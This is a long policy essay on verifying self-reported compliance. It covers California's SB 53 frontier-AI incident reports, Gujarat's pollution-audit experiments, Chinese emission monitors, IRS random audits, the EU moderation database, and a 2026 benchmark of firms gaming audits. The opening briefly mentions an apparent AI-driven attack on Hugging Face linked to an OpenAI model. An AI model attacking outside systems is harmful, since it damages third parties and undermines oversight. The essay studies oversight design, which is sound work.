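Legislators will soon have to interpret the first yearly report from the Office of Emergency Services. If companies have reported two or fewer incidents, the total will be weak evidence of how safely frontier models behaved in 2026. It would omit the Hugging Face attack and any other event that fell short of the threshold. To preserve anonymity among so few frontier developers, the office may also have to leave out details that would identify a company, even though those details often explain the incident.

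Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they see how to sort that information as one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. They are sympathetic to SB 53, and some contributors to their report have since joined organizations with a stake in the law, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, they call the law a first step and want a stronger system for evaluating models and checking companies' claims.

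They also say that "trust but verify" empowers government to verify what companies tell it, but SB 53 gives the government little power to verify incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the law doesn't authorise it to inspect a developer's logs or look for unreported incidents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

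The state could make the first report more informative without a new law. It could publish the reporting threshold next to the total and list the publicly known incidents that fell below it, so that readers don't mistake a low total for a good safety record. It could also make more use of a little-noticed provision of SB 53 that lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. The office may review those reports but does not have to. The victim of an AI attack has its own logs and no reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the break-in before OpenAI had explained it.

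## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Illinois's law requires independent audits, but SB 53 does not. An auditor can examine a company's records or take new measurements, which a regulator often lacks the staff to do. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports unfavorable findings may lose the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured how much this arrangement distorted reports of factory pollution and tested an alternative.

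### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of public policies and supported the Gujarat research.) The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering India's first system of third-party environmental audits, which began in 1996. Every year, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent the results to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

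As safeguards, the court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off an auditor for filing a false report.

Audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

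The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. An association of dye manufacturers then asked the High Court to scrap the audits. The court refused and ordered the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of its office", according to the website TaxGuru.

### The experiment

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and her colleagues worked with the board on an experiment covering all 473 plants they had identified as subject to these audits in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one.

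| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price, 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A higher fee for accurate auditors, from 2010 |

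The repeated readings are back-checks, which are independent second inspections of a sample of cases an auditor has already examined. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. They did not compete with the auditors for business, because the rules did not let colleges audit this class of plant.

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000 rupees, so the bonus did not increase the cost of the audits.

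Near the end of 2010, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, where auditors did not know their readings might be checked. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

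Readings can cluster just below a limit without anyone lying, because plants might clean up only as much as the law demands, or a regulator under industry's influence might set the limit where most plants can just meet it. In either case the back-checks would have clustered below the limit too, and they did not.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just below the limit than to measure properly and document a very low reading. The reports therefore concealed some of the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest, so the board could not have corrected them by adding the same amount to every reading.

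The next table covers all the pollutants, using percentages calculated from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Overstatement by auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

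Reported compliance was almost 18 points lower in the reformed system, although the back-checks showed slightly better compliance there. If the board had introduced the reform everywhere at once and relied only on audit reports to compare compliance with the previous year's, it might have wrongly concluded that compliance had fallen.

About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison if the kinds of plants that didn't file differed between systems. The researchers reweighted the data so that the plants that filed resembled the whole group, and still found a large fall in false reports.

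### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was only 0.05 and could easily have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the overall effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They argue against capping because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

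The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many were still over the limit afterwards. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

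Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and their figure for the cost of cutting pollution covers only equipment.

### What each part contributed

The falls in false reports and pollution can be attributed only to the whole package, because every plant in the reformed system got the same combination of changes. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks. Auditors who were paid more could go on inventing numbers if nobody checked their work.

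The reformed system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked in both systems in 2009, and 15 did in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the old system. It is also unlikely that auditors became more honest just because they had more money, since a firm could have spent the extra income on better work in both systems.

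There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. When it began in 2010, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after allowing for earlier trends. But the bonus began for all auditors in the reformed system at once, so this was not a randomised comparison. The researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year and used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the accuracy score worked. An auditor new to a plant, or one who had just seen a poor score, might have reported more pollution even without a bonus.

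The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker still. In late 2010, the colleges unexpectedly back-checked plants in the old system, and the auditors of those plants then began to report more accurately on plants in that system. In the reformed system, where auditors already expected back-checks, a recent back-check made no difference to how accurately they reported.

### Random inspections and the inspector's judgement

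The board also sends its own inspectors to factories. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a second experiment, run over the same period, in which the team tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution. Of 960 plants in three districts, the researchers randomly chose 481 for extra inspections. Each was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The board could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

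Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that inspections more than doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the board chose. When the board used its own judgement, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

The board reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, so a visit to an ordinary plant seldom had consequences. In an earlier draft of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group. The 2018 paper uses a model fitted to the experimental data to estimate that inspections targeted by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio depends on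 the model's assumptions about how the board chooses plants and how plants respond, because the experiment did not measure it directly.

An inspector's judgement can be valuable and still miss many polluters. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters. An inspector who visits 100 plants at random will find about five of them. An inspector who uses complaints and past readings to choose 100 plants might find 15, but would still miss 35. Duflo and colleagues likewise found that the board's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

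Random selection worked well in the audit experiment because it stopped factories from choosing lenient auditors. The regulator, however, had been choosing which plants to inspect in order to find heavy polluters, and random selection in the inspection experiment took that choice away. That is a good argument for letting an informed inspector choose most visits. But the regulator also needs some random visits to estimate how common violations are among all plants, as tax authorities do with random audits.

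### Whether machines remove the problem

A smokestack monitor measures pollution all day, without an auditor's incentive to win next year's contract. China has required coal power plants to use such monitors, and the plants had until July 2014 to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements, which the plants could not control.

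The monitors showed a 13.9% fall in sulphur dioxide concentrations after the deadline, while the satellite measurements fell by about half as much on average. A gap of this size does not prove false reporting. Satellites also pick up sulphur dioxide from other sources, such as factories and household stoves, so a cut at power plants alone should look smaller from space. A plant can also reduce the concentration in its exhaust while producing more exhaust in total.

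The differences between regions give more reason to suspect tampering or misreporting. Plants in three major regions had to meet a limit of 50 milligrams per cubic metre, compared with 200 in the rest of the country, according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Tracking emissions in China*. Karplus and colleagues found that monitor readings matched satellite data less closely in the areas where the limit had tightened most. Plants there had the strongest reason to tamper with their monitors or misreport the readings. However, these regions are also major commercial centres, and changes in pollution from other sources could have weakened the match.

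China also automated the public stations that measure air quality in its cities. Local governments had run the old stations, and their officials had reason to report clean air because Beijing judged them partly on it. The new stations sent readings directly to the central government. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared readings just before and after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Pollution was very unlikely to have risen that much on the day each city switched, so the old reports had probably understated it. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests the earlier figures had left people less protected than they wanted to be.

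Automation helped at the city stations because officials who could be embarrassed by the readings no longer controlled them. Smokestack monitors are also automatic, but they sit on the site of the company that faces the penalty. Regulators who rely on them still need an outside measurement, such as a satellite reading or a surprise visit with a portable instrument.

### What happened to the reform

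The board's leaders approved the new audit rules in 2012, but the rules needed the High Court's permission and could not take effect until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. The third element, on-site back-checks, was still missing in 2019, according to 3ie. Officials reviewed the audit reports themselves instead of sending colleges to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the obstacle may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

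The statewide system may therefore work less well than the one in the experiment. Auditors can no longer lose a client for reporting honestly, but they are also unlikely to be caught if they skip the measurements or take a bribe.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined reports on 26 large industrial units for 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found mismatches between the environmental auditors' chimney readings, the board's own inspection reports and, where plants had them, continuous monitors. The chapter does not give the size of the mismatches or identify which source was wrong. All the noise readings came from daytime visits, although the legal limits differ between day and night. The reports were not public, so residents could not compare them with what they saw or smelled.

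The board also had less capacity to follow up. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it collected each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. Samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of Gujarat's reform but made no changes. As of 2019, they required only that companies certify their own compliance each year. Unlike Gujarat, neither state had a court order requiring audits or an existing group of auditors to assign.

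The national government has since introduced its own Environment Audit Rules, which took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules have a designated agency certify, register and discipline auditors. Govindarajan, in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, lists random allocation of auditors among their main features. A critique published by Law and Other Things argues that the rules leave gaps in transparency and don't fully settle who has authority over what, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

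Monitors in Surat factories send live readings of particle emissions to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which used them to set up a market in pollution permits. In a randomised trial, plants in the market cut emissions by 20% to 30% relative to plants under the ordinary rules, according to J-PAL.

### Where the audit reform could work elsewhere

A back-check requires someone to measure the same thing again. A factory's waste water will be similar ten days later, but not identical, so one mismatch does not show that an auditor lied. Over many readings, an honest auditor's results should be too high about as often as they are too low, while the results of an auditor who protects clients will be too low on average. A bank's estimate of default risk is much harder to back-check, because a second expert can offer only another estimate. Test results from an audit of an AI system fall in between,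 because another auditor can repeat the test only with access to the same version of the system.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors that a company can't build a relationship with all of them, as it could with only two or three firms. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered for the reformed system than it could use. Duflo and colleagues note that some auditors, such as financial auditors, need time to learn a client's business, so an assignment might have to last several years. Back-checkers must also stay independent. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a longer period.

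More accurate reports will reduce pollution only if companies expect the regulator to act on them. Companies in Gujarat had reason to expect this, because in the year before the experiment the board had cut off water or electricity at least once at about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits. The plants most likely to face that penalty were also the ones that reduced their pollution when their auditors began to report honestly.

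## Random tax audits in the United States

Inspectors in Gujarat found more extreme polluters when they chose which sites to inspect, but an agency that audits only where it expects violations learns nothing about everyone else. If it fits its next selection model to those audits, the model will reproduce the agency's existing beliefs. To avoid this, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits a small random sample of tax returns, although the sample has shrunk.

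### How targeted audits confirm a suspicion

The feedback loop in the earlier example of two groups of factories is worst when one group is never inspected. Suppose a tax agency deals with 1,000 builders and 1,000 dentists, and 20% of each group understate their income. If it audits 100 builders a year and no dentists, after ten years it will have found about 200 cases among builders and none among dentists, and could conclude that only builders cheat. Even if the audits deterred half of the cheating builders while cheating among dentists doubled, the agency would still catch about ten builders a year and no dentists. Auditing 50 randomly chosen dentists would reveal the mistake, because about ten of them would have cheated even at the original rate.

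*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem mathematically for police patrols. In its model, an urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gets another ball of the same colour.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends only on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the red area's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If it starts with nine red balls and one black, the red area ends up with 90% of patrols on average. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate.

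Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they reach the police wherever officers are patrolling. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the safer one should get 47.6% of patrols. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46.4% if residents' reports carry half the weight in the data, but only 37.6% if they carry a tenth. These figures assume that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates.

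The IRS has run a similar risk. It plans audits of low-income taxpayers partly from the results of past audits, and it counted an audit as having corrected the return even if the taxpayer had not answered its letters. GAO warned that the IRS could select people who tend not to reply instead of people who had broken the rules. In August 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2025) recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine the AI models that select returns. Audit results are a sensible check on the models' predictions, but using them this way could create the same loop if they came only from returns that the models had picked.

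### The National Research Program

For its National Research Program, the IRS sorts individual tax returns into groups by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and the tax credits claimed. It draws a random sample from each group and weights the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners check nearly every line of these returns, whereas an ordinary audit covers only a few issues.

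The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also uses them to refit a formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS leaves targeted audits out of the data for this formula, which keeps its earlier suspicions from influencing the scores.

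The table shows how the sample has changed, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024).

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500–14,200 a year | The IRS began combining three years for each estimate |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Temporary cut, limited to returns needed for estimates of improper payments |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Fewer examiners |
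| 2019 | 8,000 | The IRS chose half by the old method and half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI-based selection only, and a pandemic backlog |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 from the whole population and 2,500 likely to need large corrections |

Other things being equal, cutting a sample from 14,200 to 4,000 makes the sampling error almost twice as large. Estimates for smaller groups lose more precision. The sample used to include more than 2,500 people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500. The IRS hopes to fill such gaps with data from ordinary audits, but it would have to correct for how it chose which returns to audit.

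The IRS (2024) estimated that the tax gap for 2022 was $696 billion, of which it expected to collect $90 billion eventually, leaving $606 billion. It also estimated that taxpayers still paid about 85% of what they owed on time. It produced these figures largely by applying compliance rates from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns to the 2022 economy. Because this method assumes that taxpayers' behaviour stayed the same, the figures are not evidence for the IRS's claim that the gap grew because of the economy and not because of their behaviour.

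The IRS was due to update its tax gap estimate in autumn 2025, but the 2022 figure was still the latest on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing how much of the gap is "addressable". Johnson, who started the IRS's current research programme on the tax gap, accepts in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that a review may be warranted but argues that it should not delay the figures.

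The delay matters more because the IRS has lost so many staff. The number of employees who examine returns and collect unpaid tax fell from 27,217 in the 2024 fiscal year to 17,517 in January 2026, according to CFO Brew. Between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, new audits of individuals fell by 30% and revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Fewer audits will usually bring in less money whether cheating is rising or falling, so these figures are of little use for judging how taxpayers behave. A random sample could show whether cheating has increased, but only if the IRS completes the audits and publishes the results. The IRS has also put off developing a process to validate the AI models that now choose the sample, citing competing priorities to GAO in May 2025.

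### Tax that examiners miss

Even a random audit undercounts evasion, because examiners don't find everything. Wages are easy to check because employers report them separately to the IRS. Taxpayers misreport about 1% of income that is reported this way, but about 55% of income with little or no outside reporting, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings. How much of that second kind of misreporting an audit finds depends more on the examiner's skill.

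The IRS corrects for this with a method called detection controlled estimation. The method compares the results of different examiners, allowing for differences between the returns they audited, and estimates what the best examiner would have found on all the returns. Suppose three examiners audit similar sets of returns and find averages of $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 in unpaid tax per return. The raw average is $3,000, and the correction raises it to $4,000.

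The correction raised the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, and the part owed by sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion. Nearly half of the published figure for individuals is therefore tax that the examiners did not find.

The corrected figure will still be too low if every examiner misses the same offshore accounts, and it may be too high if the "best" examiner has wrongly rejected valid deductions. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know which error is larger. They also said they could not check the method in the field, because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. This rules out back-checks like those in Gujarat.

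A pilot project suggests a partial substitute, which is to have two teams independently review the same returns. The pilot used returns from people with incomes above $30 million. The IRS's specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally flagged different problems from the examiners who normally do the random audits, which suggests that the current correction misses some evasion by the rich. The existing method generally needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income. The IRS has been developing a new method, but smaller samples will make any comparison of examiners harder.

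### Audits with known probabilities

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure unpaid tax. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model fitted to earlier audits predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method converts the predictions into risk scores and groups returns with similar scores into bins.
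3. It draws a bin at random, with better odds for riskier bins, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
4. It repeats the draw until it has filled the year's quota. Once the results are in, it refits the model.

The agency can adjust how strongly the draw favours risky returns. Because it knows each return's chance of selection, it can undo the imbalance afterwards with a formula that statisticians call the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

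estimated average = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum, over all audited returns, of (tax found ÷ probability of audit)

Here *N* is the number of returns in the population. A return with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 returns, so its result counts 20 times. Henderson and colleagues also apply the National Research Program's weights, because their data contain more returns from some groups than others.

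The following example, with invented numbers, covers 1,000 returns.

| | High-risk returns | Low-risk returns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of returns | 100 | 900 |
| Probability of audit | 50% | 5% |
| Audits | 50 | 45 |
| Average unpaid tax found | $4,000 | $200 |
| Total found | $200,000 | $9,000 |
| Total found ÷ probability | $400,000 | $180,000 |

The estimated total is $580,000, or $580 per return. The simple average of the 95 audits is $2,200, almost four times too high. Choosing all 95 returns at random would also have given the right average, apart from sampling error, but the audits would have found only about $55,000 in unpaid tax instead of $209,000.

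However, a few surprises can distort the estimate. If an audit found $20,000 hidden in one low-risk return, that would add $400,000 to the estimated total. The formula also fails for any group that has no chance of an audit, because no weight can make up for missing results. And it needs a large population to draw from, so a regulator that oversees only a handful of AI developers would have to sample within each company.

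Henderson and colleagues tested the method on random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each simulated policy could audit 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. All the policies selected returns at random for the first two years. The table shows the results over 20 runs.

| Policy | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
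|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most unpaid tax, though its lead over the other targeted policies was within the margin of error. Unlike the officer in the urn model, the policy did not get stuck on one group. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the model's predictions and changes in the returns from year to year kept the audits varied. An agency that cares only about revenue may therefore need less random auditing than the urn model implies, but its estimate of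 the tax gap will be less accurate.

When bias and spread are combined, the policy with a tenth of its audits random has a typical error of about 10%, compared with about 25% for the steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, so the bias column alone does not show which is more accurate. Henderson and colleagues still prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because they consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. Their case is stronger for an agency that can run more audits. With ten times as many, the spread should fall from 24.5% to about 8%, but the other policy's bias might not shrink. The simulation replayed old audits, so taxpayers could not react to the new policy, and it ignored tax that the examiners had missed.

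### Choosing what the model should predict

An agency with good data can still audit the wrong people if it fits its model to a poor target. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods, using about 148 million returns for 2014.

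Most of the disparity was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues needed data on evasion by people the IRS had not chosen to audit, so they used nearly 72,000 random audits. They fitted one model to predict how much people had overclaimed in tax credits and another to predict unpaid tax from all sources. They then simulated audits of the claimants with the highest predictions, at the same overall audit rate.

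| How claimants were selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted unpaid tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, which lead to large overclaims of credits. But the largest amounts of unpaid tax came mostly from people who hid enough business income to appear poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's main programme for choosing which claimants to audit was designed to find overclaimed credits, so it gave people who hid business income too low a priority.

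Targeting overclaimed credits explains only part of the disparity. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed them, it would have audited 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others, a smaller difference than in its actual audits. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes a claim harder to verify.

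The IRS had a practical reason for its choice, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, whom it can usually audit by post. Selecting for total unpaid tax would raise the average cost per audit roughly tenfold, but in the simulations it would also raise the average amount found from about $6,000 to $10,200, an increase far larger than the extra cost. With a fixed number of examiners, however, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants. The IRS says it has substantially reduced postal audits focused on these credits since the 2024 fiscal year, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*.

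### The burden on honest taxpayers

Random audits fall on many people who have done nothing wrong. According to Laffie's *National Research Program*, the IRS ended an earlier random audit programme amid cost overruns and complaints that it was intrusive. The IRS hoped the replacement programme would settle more cases without a meeting, but examiners selected nearly 90% of the first 46,007 cases for face-to-face audits. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, 53% of random audits found less than $200, compared with about 38% under the targeted policies. They note that an audit that finds nothing can also make people less compliant later.

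The lost revenue appears modest. In the simulation, a random audit found about $6,900 less than one chosen by Adaptive Bin Sampling, once the two policies began to differ. At that rate, 4,000 random audits would cost the IRS about $27 million a year, or 0.4% of its audit revenue in 2025. The cost is higher than this estimate because a line-by-line audit takes longer than an ordinary one, but even ten times the estimate would be only about 4% of that revenue.

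Random audits can reduce the total burden on honest taxpayers if the IRS uses the results to improve its targeting, because targeted audits also fall on honest people and are far more numerous. The IRS carried out about 780,000 audits of 2014 returns, of which only about 2% were random. If 53% of a sample of 4,000 people audited at random owed nothing significant, about 2,100 people would go through an audit for the sake of better data. If that data reduced the share of fruitless audits by one percentage point, about 7,800 people would be spared an audit at the 2014 volume.

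## Simulated firms that adapt to repeated AI audits

Unlike the taxpayers in Henderson and colleagues' simulation, companies that report to a regulator every few months can react to an audit policy by changing what they report or how they behave. Two simulations from 2026 model how they might react. One bases its setting partly on a real stream of reports, the EU's database of content-moderation decisions.

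### The EU's moderation database

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to submit a record each time they remove or restrict a user's post or account. They must give the reason and say whether software detected the problem or made the decision. The largest platforms must also publish regular summaries of their moderation, which outsiders can compare with the records because both cover much the same activity. Both come from the company, so even if they agreed, that would not prove that either is right.

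*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023; final version 2025) makes this comparison for the eight largest social media platforms, covering all 353 million records they submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023.

X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Its summary covered 54 days and described about 2 million actions. Software took 74% of the actions on accounts and 37% of those on posts. But X submitted only 466,000 records to the database over 100 days and marked none as automated. It also labelled 99.8% of the content as "synthetic media", the category for material such as AI-generated images. A regulator that relied on the database alone would have concluded that X used no software to moderate and dealt almost entirely with synthetic content.

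TikTok reported a lower share of automated removals in its summary (45%) than in the database (95%). Facebook and Instagram reported in their summaries that software had removed 94% and 98% of the content they took down, but neither marked any database record as fully automated.

These conflicts do not show that anyone meant to mislead the regulator. The summaries and the database covered only partly overlapping periods. The database's instructions defined a fully automated decision as one with no human involvement in the "decision-process", but did not define that process, so Facebook may have counted the people who check its software's accuracy as human involvement. Snapchat credited hundreds of reports to "trusted flaggers", organisations that the EU appoints to report illegal content, before the EU had appointed any. Snapchat had its own programme of the same name, and Trujillo and colleagues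 consider the misattribution an honest mistake.

The problems lasted well beyond the first 100 days. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) studied 1.58 billion records from the months around the 2024 European Parliament elections and found no significant change in reported moderation. They could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or had made changes that the database did not show.

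In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the summaries. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first results against 630 million database records and still found problems at all eight platforms. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google attributed possible overcounting to limits on tracking people across devices, although the figure referred to signed-in users.

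### A benchmark with 12 rounds of reports

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites the database's inconsistencies as background, but its simulation does not use the database's records. The simulation has 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. In each round, a company reports a figure between 0% and 100%, such as the share of its moderation decisions that were correct. The true figure changes slightly at random between rounds. The company also chooses whether its report covers 1,000 cases or only 100.

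The auditor commits to an audit policy, and the company then commits to a reporting strategy for all 12 rounds. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true figure and flags the report if

gap between reported and true figure > 1.96 × √(reported × (1 − reported) ÷ number of cases)

The right-hand side is a margin for sampling error. An honest report would exceed it about 5% of the time by chance.

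Suppose the true figure is 45% and the company reports 50%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the auditor flags the 5-point misstatement. With 100 cases, the margin grows to 9.8 points and the auditor misses it. The auditor can catch this misstatement only if the company includes at least 385 cases.

Burnat and Davidson tested five reporting strategies.

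| Strategy | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the figure from two rounds earlier |
| Drift | Adds 5 points to the true figure in every round |
| Cherry-picking | Produces five slightly different estimates and reports the highest |
| Attrition | When the true figure is below 40%, cuts the report from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 5 points |
| Off-audit drift | Reports honestly in rounds it expects the auditor to check and adds 5 points in the others |

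Cherry-picking represents a company that can choose among several defensible definitions of a measure, as banks can choose among several defensible risk models.

### What each audit policy missed

The next table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report. The attrition results come from runs that started with a true figure of 30%, so that the company used the strategy in every round.

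| Audit policy | Drift | Attrition | Off-audit drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in round 6 | 5 | Never flagged | Never flagged |
| An audit every third round | 2 | Never flagged | Never flagged |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never flagged | Never flagged |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2 | 2 | Never flagged |
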